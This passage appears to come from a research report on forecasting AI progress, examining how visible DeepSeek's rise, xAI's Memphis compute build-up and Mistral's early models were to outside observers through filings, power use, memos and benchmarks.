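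President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day, and also said that a faster and cheaper way of building AI could be good for the United States (Nolan, 2025). On 28 January the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council would review what the release meant for national security, according to TechNode (2025). The Hill reported that she blamed the Biden administration, saying it had "sat on their hands" while China developed the technology. Representative John Moolenaar called for stronger export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*.

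Speaking to reporters, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says" and relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). R1's weights had been public for about a week, so anyone with the hardware could have tested its performance, but its training cost was much harder to check.

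### Could the intelligence agencies have seen it coming?

The two main retrospectives argue that intelligence agencies could have noticed DeepSeek earlier. The Cipher Brief's piece, which urges the agencies to put more effort into foreign commercial technology, points to Chinese press coverage from 2023 that described DeepSeek's aims and its "massive" office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. In its account, the agencies missed the warning because most of their people and money still go to traditional military and security threats. Warner made a similar complaint in December 2025, saying that the agencies had seriously expanded their spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the previous two to three years, according to Newsio (2025). However, his example of a surprise was an advanced chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and he may not have had a particular failure over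 DeepSeek in mind.

The Cipher Brief acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is classified, and infers from the officials' surprise that nobody had properly warned them. That inference is shaky, because officials in a new administration had a political reason to present DeepSeek as something their predecessors had let happen, and an agency may have given a warning that nobody read. Warner's doubts are slightly better evidence, because he receives classified briefings as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee. If the agencies had given him a confident assessment of DeepSeek, he would have had less reason to ask the question, although he could not have repeated the assessment to reporters.

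The reports that Pentagon staff were using the chatbot by autumn 2024 do not settle the matter either. Senator Ted Budd's February 2025 letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer about this use (Budd, 2025) cites a Bloomberg article whose headline says that staff used the chatbot "for Days Before Block". Much of the use may therefore date from January, after DeepSeek had become widely known. We will not learn what the agencies knew unless someone declassifies their assessments.

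The Jamestown Foundation's study lists three indicators that analysts should have looked for: state recognition, location near top research institutions, and a network of affiliated companies with technical expertise.

Official awards differ widely in how much they indicate about a firm, and the "high-tech enterprise" label is the weakest signal. It brings tax breaks, export assistance and eligibility for government contracts, so any firm that qualifies has a reason to apply. In 2023, 13,191 firms held it in Zhejiang alone, and an analyst spending one hour on each would have needed about six and a half working years. High-Flyer's technology company also held the label, but an analyst who reached that company in 2020 would have found the technical arm of a trading firm. Restricting the search to Hangzhou's list of innovative smaller firms would have cut the time to about eight months, also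 at one hour per firm.

Drafting the national data-security standard was a much rarer distinction, with only 30 main drafters. But the standard covers automated decisions based on personal information, which has little to do with training a frontier model, and the other 29 drafters would have looked just as promising. The Jamestown Foundation also cites Liang's meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, as a late example of recognition. The state news agency Xinhua reported the meeting on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, which was too late to serve as a warning.

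Location was no better a signal, and the two retrospectives point to different cities. The Cipher Brief would have looked first at Hangzhou, which offers model developers up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) a year towards computing costs, but it gives no evidence that DeepSeek received any of this money. High-Flyer had paid four times as much for its second cluster out of its own funds, so it was not an obvious candidate for a subsidy. The Jamestown Foundation puts more weight on DeepSeek's Beijing office. Users of online forums speculated that the company was close to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, partly because one of the academy's institutes was a few doors away. Jamestown says no available evidence confirms this. Many Chinese technology companies have offices in Zhongguancun, where DeepSeek's is, and its 2,000 square metres are ordinary for the area.

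The network of affiliates is the most useful of the three because anyone who had already found DeepSeek could trace it to High-Flyer and from there to its chips. The study also lists five companies that hold DeepSeek's intellectual property, but its source for this is a Chinese trade publication of 28 January 2025, a week after R1 came out. Starting from High-Flyer and finding DeepSeek would have been much harder, because a hedge fund's network of companies doesn't stand out until one of them trains a model.

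By July 2024, a journalist had narrowed the field without any of these indicators. In the interview that ChinaTalk later translated, Waves counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, including DeepSeek. It described DeepSeek as the only company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, and the only one of the seven that did research without making consumer products or raising outside money. Liang guessed that two or three of the other six might survive. Choosing among seven start-ups was much easier than sorting through 13,191 firms, but other start-ups may have rented chips that Waves didn't count, and a forecaster would still have had to decide that chips mattered more than sales or famous backers.

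### Explanations for the surprise

Language explains little of the surprise. DeepSeek published its papers in English, and Yicai Global, Clark and SemiAnalysis covered the company in English too. The interviews with Liang reached English readers late, which made the company's strategy harder to understand, but many Chinese readers were also surprised. ChinaTalk claimed on 28 January 2025 that China's own AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. That seems too strong, since V2 had started a price war in May 2024, and the same article misdates Liang's second interview. Even so, Chinese speakers do not seem to have had much of an advantage. In July, Waves quoted praise from Clark and Patel to show its readers how good V2 was.

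Low expectations of a hedge fund are a better explanation for the early period. In May 2023, Waves asked Liang why a quant fund would want to build a large model. Liu wrote after the event that few people had expected innovation in large models to come from quant funds, a corner of the securities market that had nearly faced strict regulation. Other accounts called DeepSeek a side project. But such a reputation matters less once there is a model to test. By May 2024, SemiAnalysis was judging V2 by its price and scores, and the hedge fund connection was mostly an interesting detail for journalists. Anyone who still dismissed DeepSeek in late 2024 because of that connection had not looked at its releases.

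Calvello thinks Americans were surprised because they wrongly assumed that their lead was insurmountable, that capital alone would protect it, and that export controls would hold China back. As evidence for the second assumption, he cites a Bloomberg report about the head of a well-known AI company who was asked at a private dinner in 2024 what protected his business from competitors. The executive answered that nobody else had raised as many billions. The assumptions were easier to defend in 2023, when Chinese models generally did worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese, according to Fortune (2025).

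Clark and Thorbecke both remarked in 2024 that DeepSeek had done well despite the restrictions on chips, which suggests that some people expected export controls to hold it back. But High-Flyer had publicly disclosed that it had A100s from before the ban, and SemiAnalysis later attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the delay before the controls took effect. Anyone who inferred from the rules that DeepSeek had no chips had not checked whether it did.

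The most specific account of what American officials expected comes from Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies. She told a conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI told them it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek arrived five months later, within that range. Mulligan said OpenAI hadn't expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese, and that this was jarring for the government as well.

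This is one company's recollection, but it fits what Liang had said about V2 a year earlier. He told Waves that V2's innovations would have been ordinary in the United States, and that they surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made them. The Japan Times published a harsher version of this explanation that blamed American exceptionalism and xenophobia. Mulligan's account could be true without either. Officials could have assumed that OpenAI's nearest rivals were American simply because the companies they dealt with, Google and Anthropic, were.

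Cost seems to have mattered more to investors than whether they had heard of DeepSeek. The News International's *US evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security* reported that they sold technology shares worldwide over a "low-cost" Chinese model that might threaten the American leaders. An investor could have known all about DeepSeek and still sold Nvidia, on the theory that developers would now need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had already published its $5.576 million cost figure with V3, a month before the crash. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, checked the arithmetic and found the figure plausible for the final training run alone. SemiAnalysis said it was not surprised that a given level of ability needed less compute over time, and pointed out that GPT-4o, the model people kept comparing V3 with, had come out in May 2024.

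The crash fits the spread of DeepSeek's app better than the publication of any fact about the company. The Cipher Brief reported that the app was the most downloaded in over 120 countries within days of R1's release. Investors who would never have read a technical report could try the model on their phones, and they knew that other investors were trying it too. This is a guess about investors' thinking, and it doesn't explain why professional analysts, whose job includes reading technical reports, had not raised the question of cost more loudly in December.

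## How much of xAI's build-up was public?

Journalists were writing about xAI before the company existed, because Elon Musk already ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter and had helped found OpenAI. Few people outside China paid attention to DeepSeek until it had released models. Outsiders learned early what Musk intended and whom he was hiring. Information about xAI's computing power was less reliable, and much of it came from people concerned with other issues, such as taxes or air pollution.

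### February to November 2023

On 27 February 2023, The Information reported that Musk had approached AI researchers about forming a lab to build an alternative to ChatGPT. He wanted Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left Google's DeepMind and specialised in the kind of model behind chatbots, to lead the work. Babuschkin gave the reporters an interview. Reuters relayed the report, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star published it the next day as *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023).

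Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, with himself as the only director and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, as secretary. According to Silicon Republic, the Wall Street Journal was the first to obtain the filing and reported it on 14 April, five weeks after the incorporation. The company had also authorised the sale of 100 million shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reportedly seeking to launch AI startup* (2023). That suggested Musk would bring in investors but did not show how much money he wanted.

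By 11 April, Business Insider had reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter. The project involved a large language model, and the chips would probably go to one of Twitter's two remaining data centres, in Atlanta and Portland, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*. An interviewer asked Musk about the purchase on the evening of 11 April, according to iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for AI Project at Twitter, Says Report* (2023). He replied that "everyone and their dog" seemed to be buying GPUs and that Twitter and Tesla certainly were, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says*. He neither denied the report nor confirmed the number.

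Nobody had said which type of GPU Musk bought, which mattered as much as the number. Nvidia's H100 could train large models up to nine times faster than the older A100. In theory, 10,000 A100s running at full speed would need about three months to match GPT-4's training compute, while the same number of H100s would need a couple of weeks. The reported price suggested he had bought A100s. Business Insider's sources put the purchase in the tens of millions of dollars, or under $10,000 per GPU, when one retailer was charging $30,603 for an H100. But Globaia's compilation of data-centre records lists about 11,000 H100s and only 1,448 A100s in the Atlanta building. If most of those came from the 2023 order, Business Insider's report was roughly right about the number of chips but gave far too low a price.

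On 14 April the Financial Times reported that Musk had hired about half a dozen engineers, including Babuschkin, and was talking to investors in SpaceX and Tesla. Days later, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reported that he had announced the project on Fox News. In late March, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter was a misleading guide to his own plans, because he had already registered his company.

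xAI launched its website on 12 July. It listed 12 men, including Musk, and most had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. One was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, a co-author of the 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. The site also described xAI as separate from Twitter's parent company but working closely with it, which made it likely that xAI could train on Twitter posts.

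xAI announced its first model on 3 November. According to *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company first trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype, Grok-0, and then Grok-1, which it called the best it could do "with 2 months of training". Only a limited number of users in the United States could try the model.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Inflection-1 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 35.4% | 63.2% | 67% |
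| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| School word problems (GSM8k) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH) | 23.5% | 16.0% | 23.9% | 42.5% |

xAI ran these tests itself, and the programming result flatters Grok-1. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek gave GPT-4 84.1% on the same test, so the gap was either 4 points or 21, depending on the version of GPT-4 and the way of prompting it. To rule out memorised answers, xAI also marked the models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam that appeared after it had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%. The announcement also included a recruiting pitch that was a signal in itself, in which xAI said that its next jump in capabilities would require training runs on "tens of thousands of accelerators".

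### Securities filings, funding rounds and a tax break

American companies that sell shares privately usually have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission soon after the first sale. In December 2023, xAI filed such a notice for a $1 billion offering, of which it had already sold more than $134 million. It also disclosed a binding agreement for the remaining $865 million, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI start-up xAI looks to raise $1 billion, filing shows*. Musk responded in a post the next day, "We are not raising money right now." This could have been narrowly true, because investors had already committed to the whole sum, but a reader who trusted the post over the filing would not have known about the offering.

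The press also reported on the next round before xAI announced it. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that Musk wanted up to $6 billion, and he denied that he was raising money. By April the press was reporting talks about raising $3 billion, as Fortune (2024) recounted. xAI announced a $6 billion round in May. At retail prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion before servers, networking and a building, so the round was the first public sign that xAI could pay for a cluster on that scale.

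The other records of the build-up came from Atlanta. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter) asked a development agency in Fulton County for a property tax discount on AI equipment and used Portland as a competing option to press for it. According to Globaia, the agency approved the $700 million project on 23 January 2024. Through a freedom-of-information request, Mathews (2025) obtained the final agreement for her Fortune article *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment*. On 26 December 2024, X and xAI had signed the agreement, which covered equipment for training large language models. The agency's chairman told her that xAI had joined the talks "probably nine months ago".

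The Atlanta chips were therefore on record under X's name for most of the time. An outsider searching the county's files for xAI in early 2024 would probably have found nothing. But the $700 million sum was a useful clue for anyone who knew that X and xAI were linked, because it was far more than a social network needed to run its website.

### Memphis

Musk told investors in a May 2024 presentation that xAI would link 100,000 H100s into one computer and have it running by autumn 2025, Gardizy reported in *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’*. Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI was then renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle, and that Musk often promises tight deadlines and misses them.

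Memphis learned of xAI's plan for a supercomputer there on 5 June, when the local chamber of commerce announced it in *Velocity Meets Potency* (Greater Memphis Chamber, 2024). The press release listed approvals that xAI still needed from a local development agency and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region's power. Staff at the city utility had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the councillor for the district, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, heard about the project on the evening news, according to *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (Michigan Public, 2024). The chamber's president refused to name the site, citing "global security concerns". But the press release mentioned a former factory and thanked its owner, Phoenix Investors, and the local press soon connected the project with the old Electrolux plant, which is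 among the topics listed on *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build ‘gigafactory of compute’ in Memphis* (Hardiman, 2024).

In early September Musk posted that the computer, Colossus, had come online over the Labor Day weekend, 122 days after work began. If it came online on 2 September, work began about 3 May, a month before the announcement, so the public had roughly three months' notice. Epoch AI and the Greater Memphis Chamber both date the first 100,000 GPUs to within a day of 2 September. The date of the doubling to 200,000 is less certain. The chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives 4 December 2024, but Epoch AI gives 17 February 2025. The chamber also announced a further expansion to more than a million GPUs at a luncheon on 4 December (*xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer*, 2024), so its date may be that of the announcement and not the installation. Epoch AI's dates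 are also uncertain, because new filings and images arrive only occasionally.

xAI asked for a tax break in Atlanta but not in Memphis. Memphis's mayor presented this as good news for the city, but it also left no tax agreement for a reporter to request. When NPR asked for the utility's contracts with xAI, the utility refused because the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee.

### From megawatts to GPUs

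After residents complained, the utility disclosed that the site would need 150 megawatts of electricity and a million gallons of water a day at full capacity. Either figure is enough to estimate the site's size.

The conversion requires the power per GPU for a whole site, including cooling and networking. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists H100 clusters with their power: 8,000 chips at 11 megawatts, 8,192 at 12 and 10,000 at 15. This works out at 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At the higher figure,

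number of GPUs ≈ 150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per GPU = 100,000.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a ratio of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, which would imply about 115,000 H100s. Both estimates fit what Musk had told investors, and the utility had no obvious reason to exaggerate in his favor.

The water figure points to the same scale. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes roughly 2.4 megajoules, so evaporating a million gallons (about 3.8 million kilograms) a day would remove about 105 megawatts of heat. This is only a rough check, because some of the water would drain away instead and air may remove part of the heat.

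These figures were for the finished site. An outsider could estimate how many chips were running in September 2024, when Musk said Colossus was online, only from the power supply. The utility had approved 50 megawatts, and TVA was still considering the other 100. The physical connection was only 8 megawatts until November, according to Data Center Dynamics. xAI made up the difference with at least 18 portable gas turbines. Environmental lawyers estimated that these could supply 50,000 homes, or 75 megawatts at the utility's rate of 150 megawatts per 100,000 homes. The turbines that campaigners photographed at the site the following spring averaged about 12 megawatts each, and 18 of that size would supply 217. With 8 to 50 megawatts from the grid, the total was between 83 and 267 megawatts, enough for 55,000 to 180,000 H100s. Musk's claim of 100,000 was plausible, but an outsider couldn't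 confirm it from the turbine count.

The next table turns the evidence into training capacity. The last column scales up the peak-speed figure for 10,000 H100s.

| Public by | Evidence | H100s | Most operations in 90 days | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Business Insider's sources | 10,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | They may have been A100s |
| May 2024 | Report of the Oracle rental | 16,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | No confirmation from either company |
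| September 2024 | 150 megawatts requested | 100,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | A request for future power |
| September 2024 | Turbines and grid supply | 55,000–180,000 | 0.8–2.7 × 10²⁷ | Size of the turbines |
| April 2025 | 35 turbines in aerial images | Up to 280,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | Some may be spares |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a fifth of what 100,000 H100s could do in 90 days at peak, and about 16 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. So anyone who did this arithmetic in the autumn of 2024 could have concluded that xAI could train a model with over ten times GPT-4's compute within months.

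### Turbines, permits and opposition

xAI brought in turbines for Colossus instead of waiting for a grid connection. The first appeared in June 2024, and xAI had no air permits for them. The county health department said that it had no authority over portable turbines unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and referred the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency, which said it was looking into it. An analyst who knew that data centres of this size typically wait years for a grid connection, and saw that TVA had not approved the power, might reasonably have dated Colossus to 2025 or 2026.

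This makes air permits less useful for tracking data centres. Colossus had no air permit until July 2025, when the county allowed 15 turbines, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The first two sources on Epoch AI's list for the site, an electricity provider's disclosure from May 2025 and that July permit, both came out after Grok 3.

The most detailed independent evidence before then came from people worried about air quality. The plant is in South Memphis, close to historically Black neighbourhoods where life expectancy is 10 years lower than in other parts of the city. In April 2025 local groups and their lawyers obtained aerial photographs with the help of the organisation SouthWings. They counted 35 turbines, more than xAI had applied to run, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s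 xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

Thermal images, unlike ordinary photographs, show which turbines are hot and so probably running. The mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were in use, but thermal images showed heat from 33, as Willison (2025) noted, citing the Guardian. On 1 May 2025 the site began drawing 150 megawatts from a new substation and had batteries for another 150, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). About half the operating turbines were to stay until a second substation was ready that autumn.

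Utilities could also see swings in power use that nobody else could. Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 that training made power use jump by 10 or 20 megawatts at a time and that "the electrical system freaks out about that". Steel mills can cause swings too, but a utility that knows its customer runs GPUs could probably tell from the load when a large training run was under way.

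### Did the chips or the first model better predict Grok 3?

Few observers publicly predicted how far xAI would get. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the rival Inflection AI, said at the July 2023 launch that Musk had the credentials to advance the technology. After the Grok-1 announcement, Fortune (2023) noted that the model's scores fell short of GPT-4's and that it was unclear whether anyone independent had verified them. S&P Global's analysts left xAI off their early 2024 list of 14 leading start-ups. Data Center Dynamics' doubts about Musk's deadline were reasonable given his history, but Colossus was running a year before the date he had given investors. None of these sources forecast that xAI would reach the frontier, or when. The investors who put in $6 billion came closest to such a forecast, though a valuation can rise on Musk's name alone.

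Grok-1 was a poor guide to xAI's later development. It tied with Inflection-1 on the school math word problems and beat it by 0.3 points on the multiple-choice questions, although it was well ahead in programming. Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and a forecaster who looked only at the two companies' first models would have had little reason to expect their futures to differ so much. Grok-1 did show that a team a few months old could complete a training run and produce a usable model.

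The chips were a better predictor. A training run that takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s would take more than 18 months on the 16,000 that xAI was reportedly renting in May 2024, assuming the same share of peak speed. Grok 3 could not have come out in February 2025 without a much larger cluster. When it came out, it was the largest training run in Epoch AI's data. The two larger runs, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, came later.

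Compute predicted the size of the training run more directly than the quality of the model, since a company can waste a large cluster. The forecast also depended on evidence that the cluster existed. In May 2024 that evidence was a promise to investors from Musk, who had a record of missed deadlines. By September there was a power figure from a utility, a row of turbines, and a date on which Musk said the cluster had started running. Someone who waited for that evidence would still have had about five months before Grok 3 was released.

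### xAI in 2026

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI. Its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, according to Epoch AI, which lists Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. Anthropic also has access to more than 300 megawatts at the first Colossus, most of that site's capacity. An outsider who measured both sites would now overestimate the compute that SpaceXAI keeps for its own models.

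Musk's announcements still need checking against satellite images. When he said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite image, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site's gas turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and outsiders have struggled to count them. Civil rights and environmental groups believed there were 33 when they sued in April 2026. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

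## How did Mistral release a strong model within months of its founding?

Mistral AI started in Paris in spring 2023 without a hedge fund's chips or a famous owner. On 27 September, less than four months after its first employee began work, it released Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Outsiders who had heard of the company expected a first model in 2024. The best clues to what was coming were the founders' earlier work and a leaked investor memo.

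### Founders, money and a memo

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had spent nearly three years at Google's DeepMind, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, according to the French engineering school École Polytechnique. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that matched much larger ones because its developers had trained it on more text. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, a family of fairly small models that Meta announced in February 2023. All three had published research on getting good results from models of modest size, so a reader of those papers could have guessed what they would build first.

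Mistral AI dates its founding to April 2023, its first employee to 5 June and its seed round to 13 June. The round raised €105 million at a valuation of €240 million, and The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023) called it Europe's largest ever seed round. *Building With Mistral* (2023), the announcement by lead investor Lightspeed, named the founders and their former employers. Major outlets reported the news within a day, but much of the coverage, including Taylor's *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* (2023), dwelt on the lack of a product.

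On 21 June, the European start-up news site Sifted published the pitch memo that had persuaded Mistral's investors. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, reported that some people saw the funding round as the launch of a possible rival to OpenAI, while others saw it as a sign that investors could no longer tell good AI companies from bad ones. One of the investors told them that a key reason for backing Mistral was that few people had the founders' experience.

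The founders' seven-page *mistral.ai strategic memo* gave more detail about their plans than Musk or Liang had given the public at the same stage. They intended to rent 1,536 H100s for a year from September 2023, building up to that number over the summer. By the end of 2023, they planned to have trained a family of models that beat ChatGPT 3.5. They expected to raise 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models "exceeding GPT-4 capacities". They planned to release some models openly and keep the strongest for customers who negotiated access.

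Readers of the memo could have estimated that the seed round would cover the planned computing. Running 1,536 chips for a year takes 13.5 million GPU-hours. At $2 to $2.50 an hour, typical cloud prices that September, that would cost $27–34 million, less than a third of the seed round. At peak speed, the cluster could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. At a third of peak speed, a run of GPT-4's size would take seven or eight months, leaving little of the year for other work. This fits the founders' view that they needed another round to go beyond GPT-4.

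Outsiders could not check the founders' most important claim, that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than public methods.

### Three releases in five months

| Date | Model | Parameters | Access | Known compute | Rented from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | Open weights | About 200,000 GPU-hours | CoreWeave, with help from the Leonardo supercomputer |
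| 8 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion, of which 12.9 billion work on each token | Open weights | Undisclosed | CoreWeave and Scaleway |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | Undisclosed | Commercial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Mistral told Sifted that its first model took 200,000 GPU-hours to train. From that figure, Smith (2023), in *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, estimated that the compute cost $400,000 to $450,000, or about 0.4% of the seed round. Mensch later told the investor Elad Gil that the company had started with no GPUs and trained the model on about 500 (Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*). With 500 GPUs, the training would take less than 17 days. Mistral spent the rest of the summer hiring, collecting data and writing the training software.

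In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) compared their model with Meta's Llama models, running every test themselves. It beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is almost twice its size, on every test. In blind comparisons on a public website, people preferred its answers 5,020 times and the Llama 2 model's 4,143 times. However, on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, two other 13-billion-parameter models scored slightly higher.

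Mistral also promoted the model as the smallest to score above 60% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that xAI used for Grok-1. It scored 60.1%, about 10 points below GPT-3.5's score in xAI's table and 26 below GPT-4's, so Mistral 7B was a very good small model but far behind the frontier.

Outsiders had more warning of Mixtral. The founders had mentioned mixtures of experts in the memo. On the day Mistral 7B came out, Mistral AI announced in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that it was already training much larger models and "shifting toward novel architectures". Four months after the seed round, Kate Clark and Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Mistral, a Wannabe OpenAI of Europe, Seeks $300 Million* that investors were expected to value the company at over $1 billion.

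Even so, the release was abrupt. Mistral posted a download link without explanation on 8 December and, according to Willison, published a description three days later. In that description, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), Mistral claimed that Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. Independent evidence was similar. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) noted that Mixtral ranked just ahead of GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro on a leaderboard of human votes, with GPT-4 clearly in the lead. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, so readers could not estimate Mixtral's compute as they could for DeepSeek's V2.

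Mistral launched Mistral Large alongside a chatbot, Le Chat, and a partnership with Microsoft. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Microsoft also made a small investment. According to *The meaning of Mistral*, the model was smaller than GPT-4 but "nearly rivals" it in reasoning. The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI* reported that Mistral's latest model, apparently this one, cost much less to train than the $100 million OpenAI seems to have spent on GPT-4.

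### The memo's schedule and what Mistral delivered

| Plan in the memo | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard "by a large margin", and beat all open models | End of 2023 | Mixtral, December 2023, level with GPT-3.5 or slightly ahead |
| Embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search | First half of 2024 | December 2023 |
| An assistant that runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory | First half of 2024 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
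| Extra context of millions of words | First half of 2024 | Not delivered when Mistral Large came out |
| The best open model with text and visual output | End of June 2024 | No image model among the main releases up to May 2024 |
| Raise 200 million to train models beyond GPT-4 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second round closed in December 2023; Mistral Large close behind GPT-4 |

Mistral raised money and released language models early, but it was late on nearly everything else. Running Mistral 7B on a laptop took some compression, since Mistral AI's documentation puts the model's memory needs at 4 to 16 gigabytes, depending on how precisely the computer stores the weights. After Mixtral came out, the newsletter Ben's Bites' *How Mistral AI, an OpenAI competitor, rocketed to $2Bn in <12 months* judged that it beat GPT-3.5, though not by a large margin. Mensch told Gil that images were not yet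 a focus and that Mistral wanted its models to handle longer text. In a summary of a conference talk by a Mistral researcher, AI Engineer (2024) lists only text and code models among the company's first-year releases.

The memo was more accurate about timing than the company's public statements. In June 2023, The Next Web reported that Mistral planned to launch a language model in early 2024. When Mistral 7B arrived, SiliconANGLE (2023) inferred that the work was going faster than expected. A reader of the memo would have expected the first models by December, still three months after Mistral 7B came out. Perhaps the founders had not yet decided to release a small model on its own. Mensch said they saw developers building on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, thought the model wasn't good enough, and concluded they could make a much better one.

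Mistral's fundraising memo was useful evidence of what the company would do because an outsider could easily test some of its contents, by looking up the founders' papers and pricing the chips. Such memos are usually poor evidence, since founders have reason to exaggerate. Mistral's broader ambition, to offer the best technology in the field "within 4 years", was of no use to a forecaster in 2023.

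### Why the warning was so short

Mistral 7B came out 106 days after the company's seed round. Most of the work it depended on came earlier, because the founders had learned to train language models at their previous employers. Two more of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, had followed Lample and Lacroix to Mistral by October 2023, according to the author list of Jiang et al. Journalists could have noticed these departures, and an analyst might reasonably have dated the start of Mistral's preparation to the Chinchilla and LLaMA papers instead of the company's registration. But many other people had also worked on well-known models, and in early 2023 nothing distinguished the three who were about to found Mistral.

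The small size of the first model mattered as much. A team that needs only 200,000 GPU-hours does not have to raise billions, build a data center or wait for a grid connection. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip typical of H100 sites, 500 GPUs draw about 0.75 megawatts, and the full cluster in the memo would have drawn about 2.3 megawatts. Both loads are far too small for satellite surveys to detect. By comparison, xAI's site in Memphis needed 150 megawatts.

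Mistral did not own the building or the electricity either. It rented chips from CoreWeave, an American cloud provider that already had them. CoreWeave says quick access to its H100s was part of the reason Mistral could release a model so soon. A photograph of a CoreWeave data centre would not have revealed whether the customer was Mistral or a film studio. CoreWeave knew who was renting and how many chips they used, but outsiders had to wait. Mistral AI thanked CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, in its release announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), on the day the model came out.

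The leaked memo partly filled this gap by showing the public, from 21 June, how many chips Mistral meant to rent and when, although the founders had not named the cloud providers. Without the leak, outsiders would have known that Mistral had €105 million and could have guessed that much of it would go on chips, but the number of chips and the rental date would have stayed private until September.

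Data preparation was even harder to observe. Mensch told Smith that the team had put a lot of effort into data, and people in the industry told The Economist that Mistral was "really clever" at curation, such as filtering out repetitive text. In the memo, the founders promised licensed material from investors who were also publishers, and such a deal could have become public. But Mistral described Mixtral's training data only as text from the open web.

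### Frontier or open weights?

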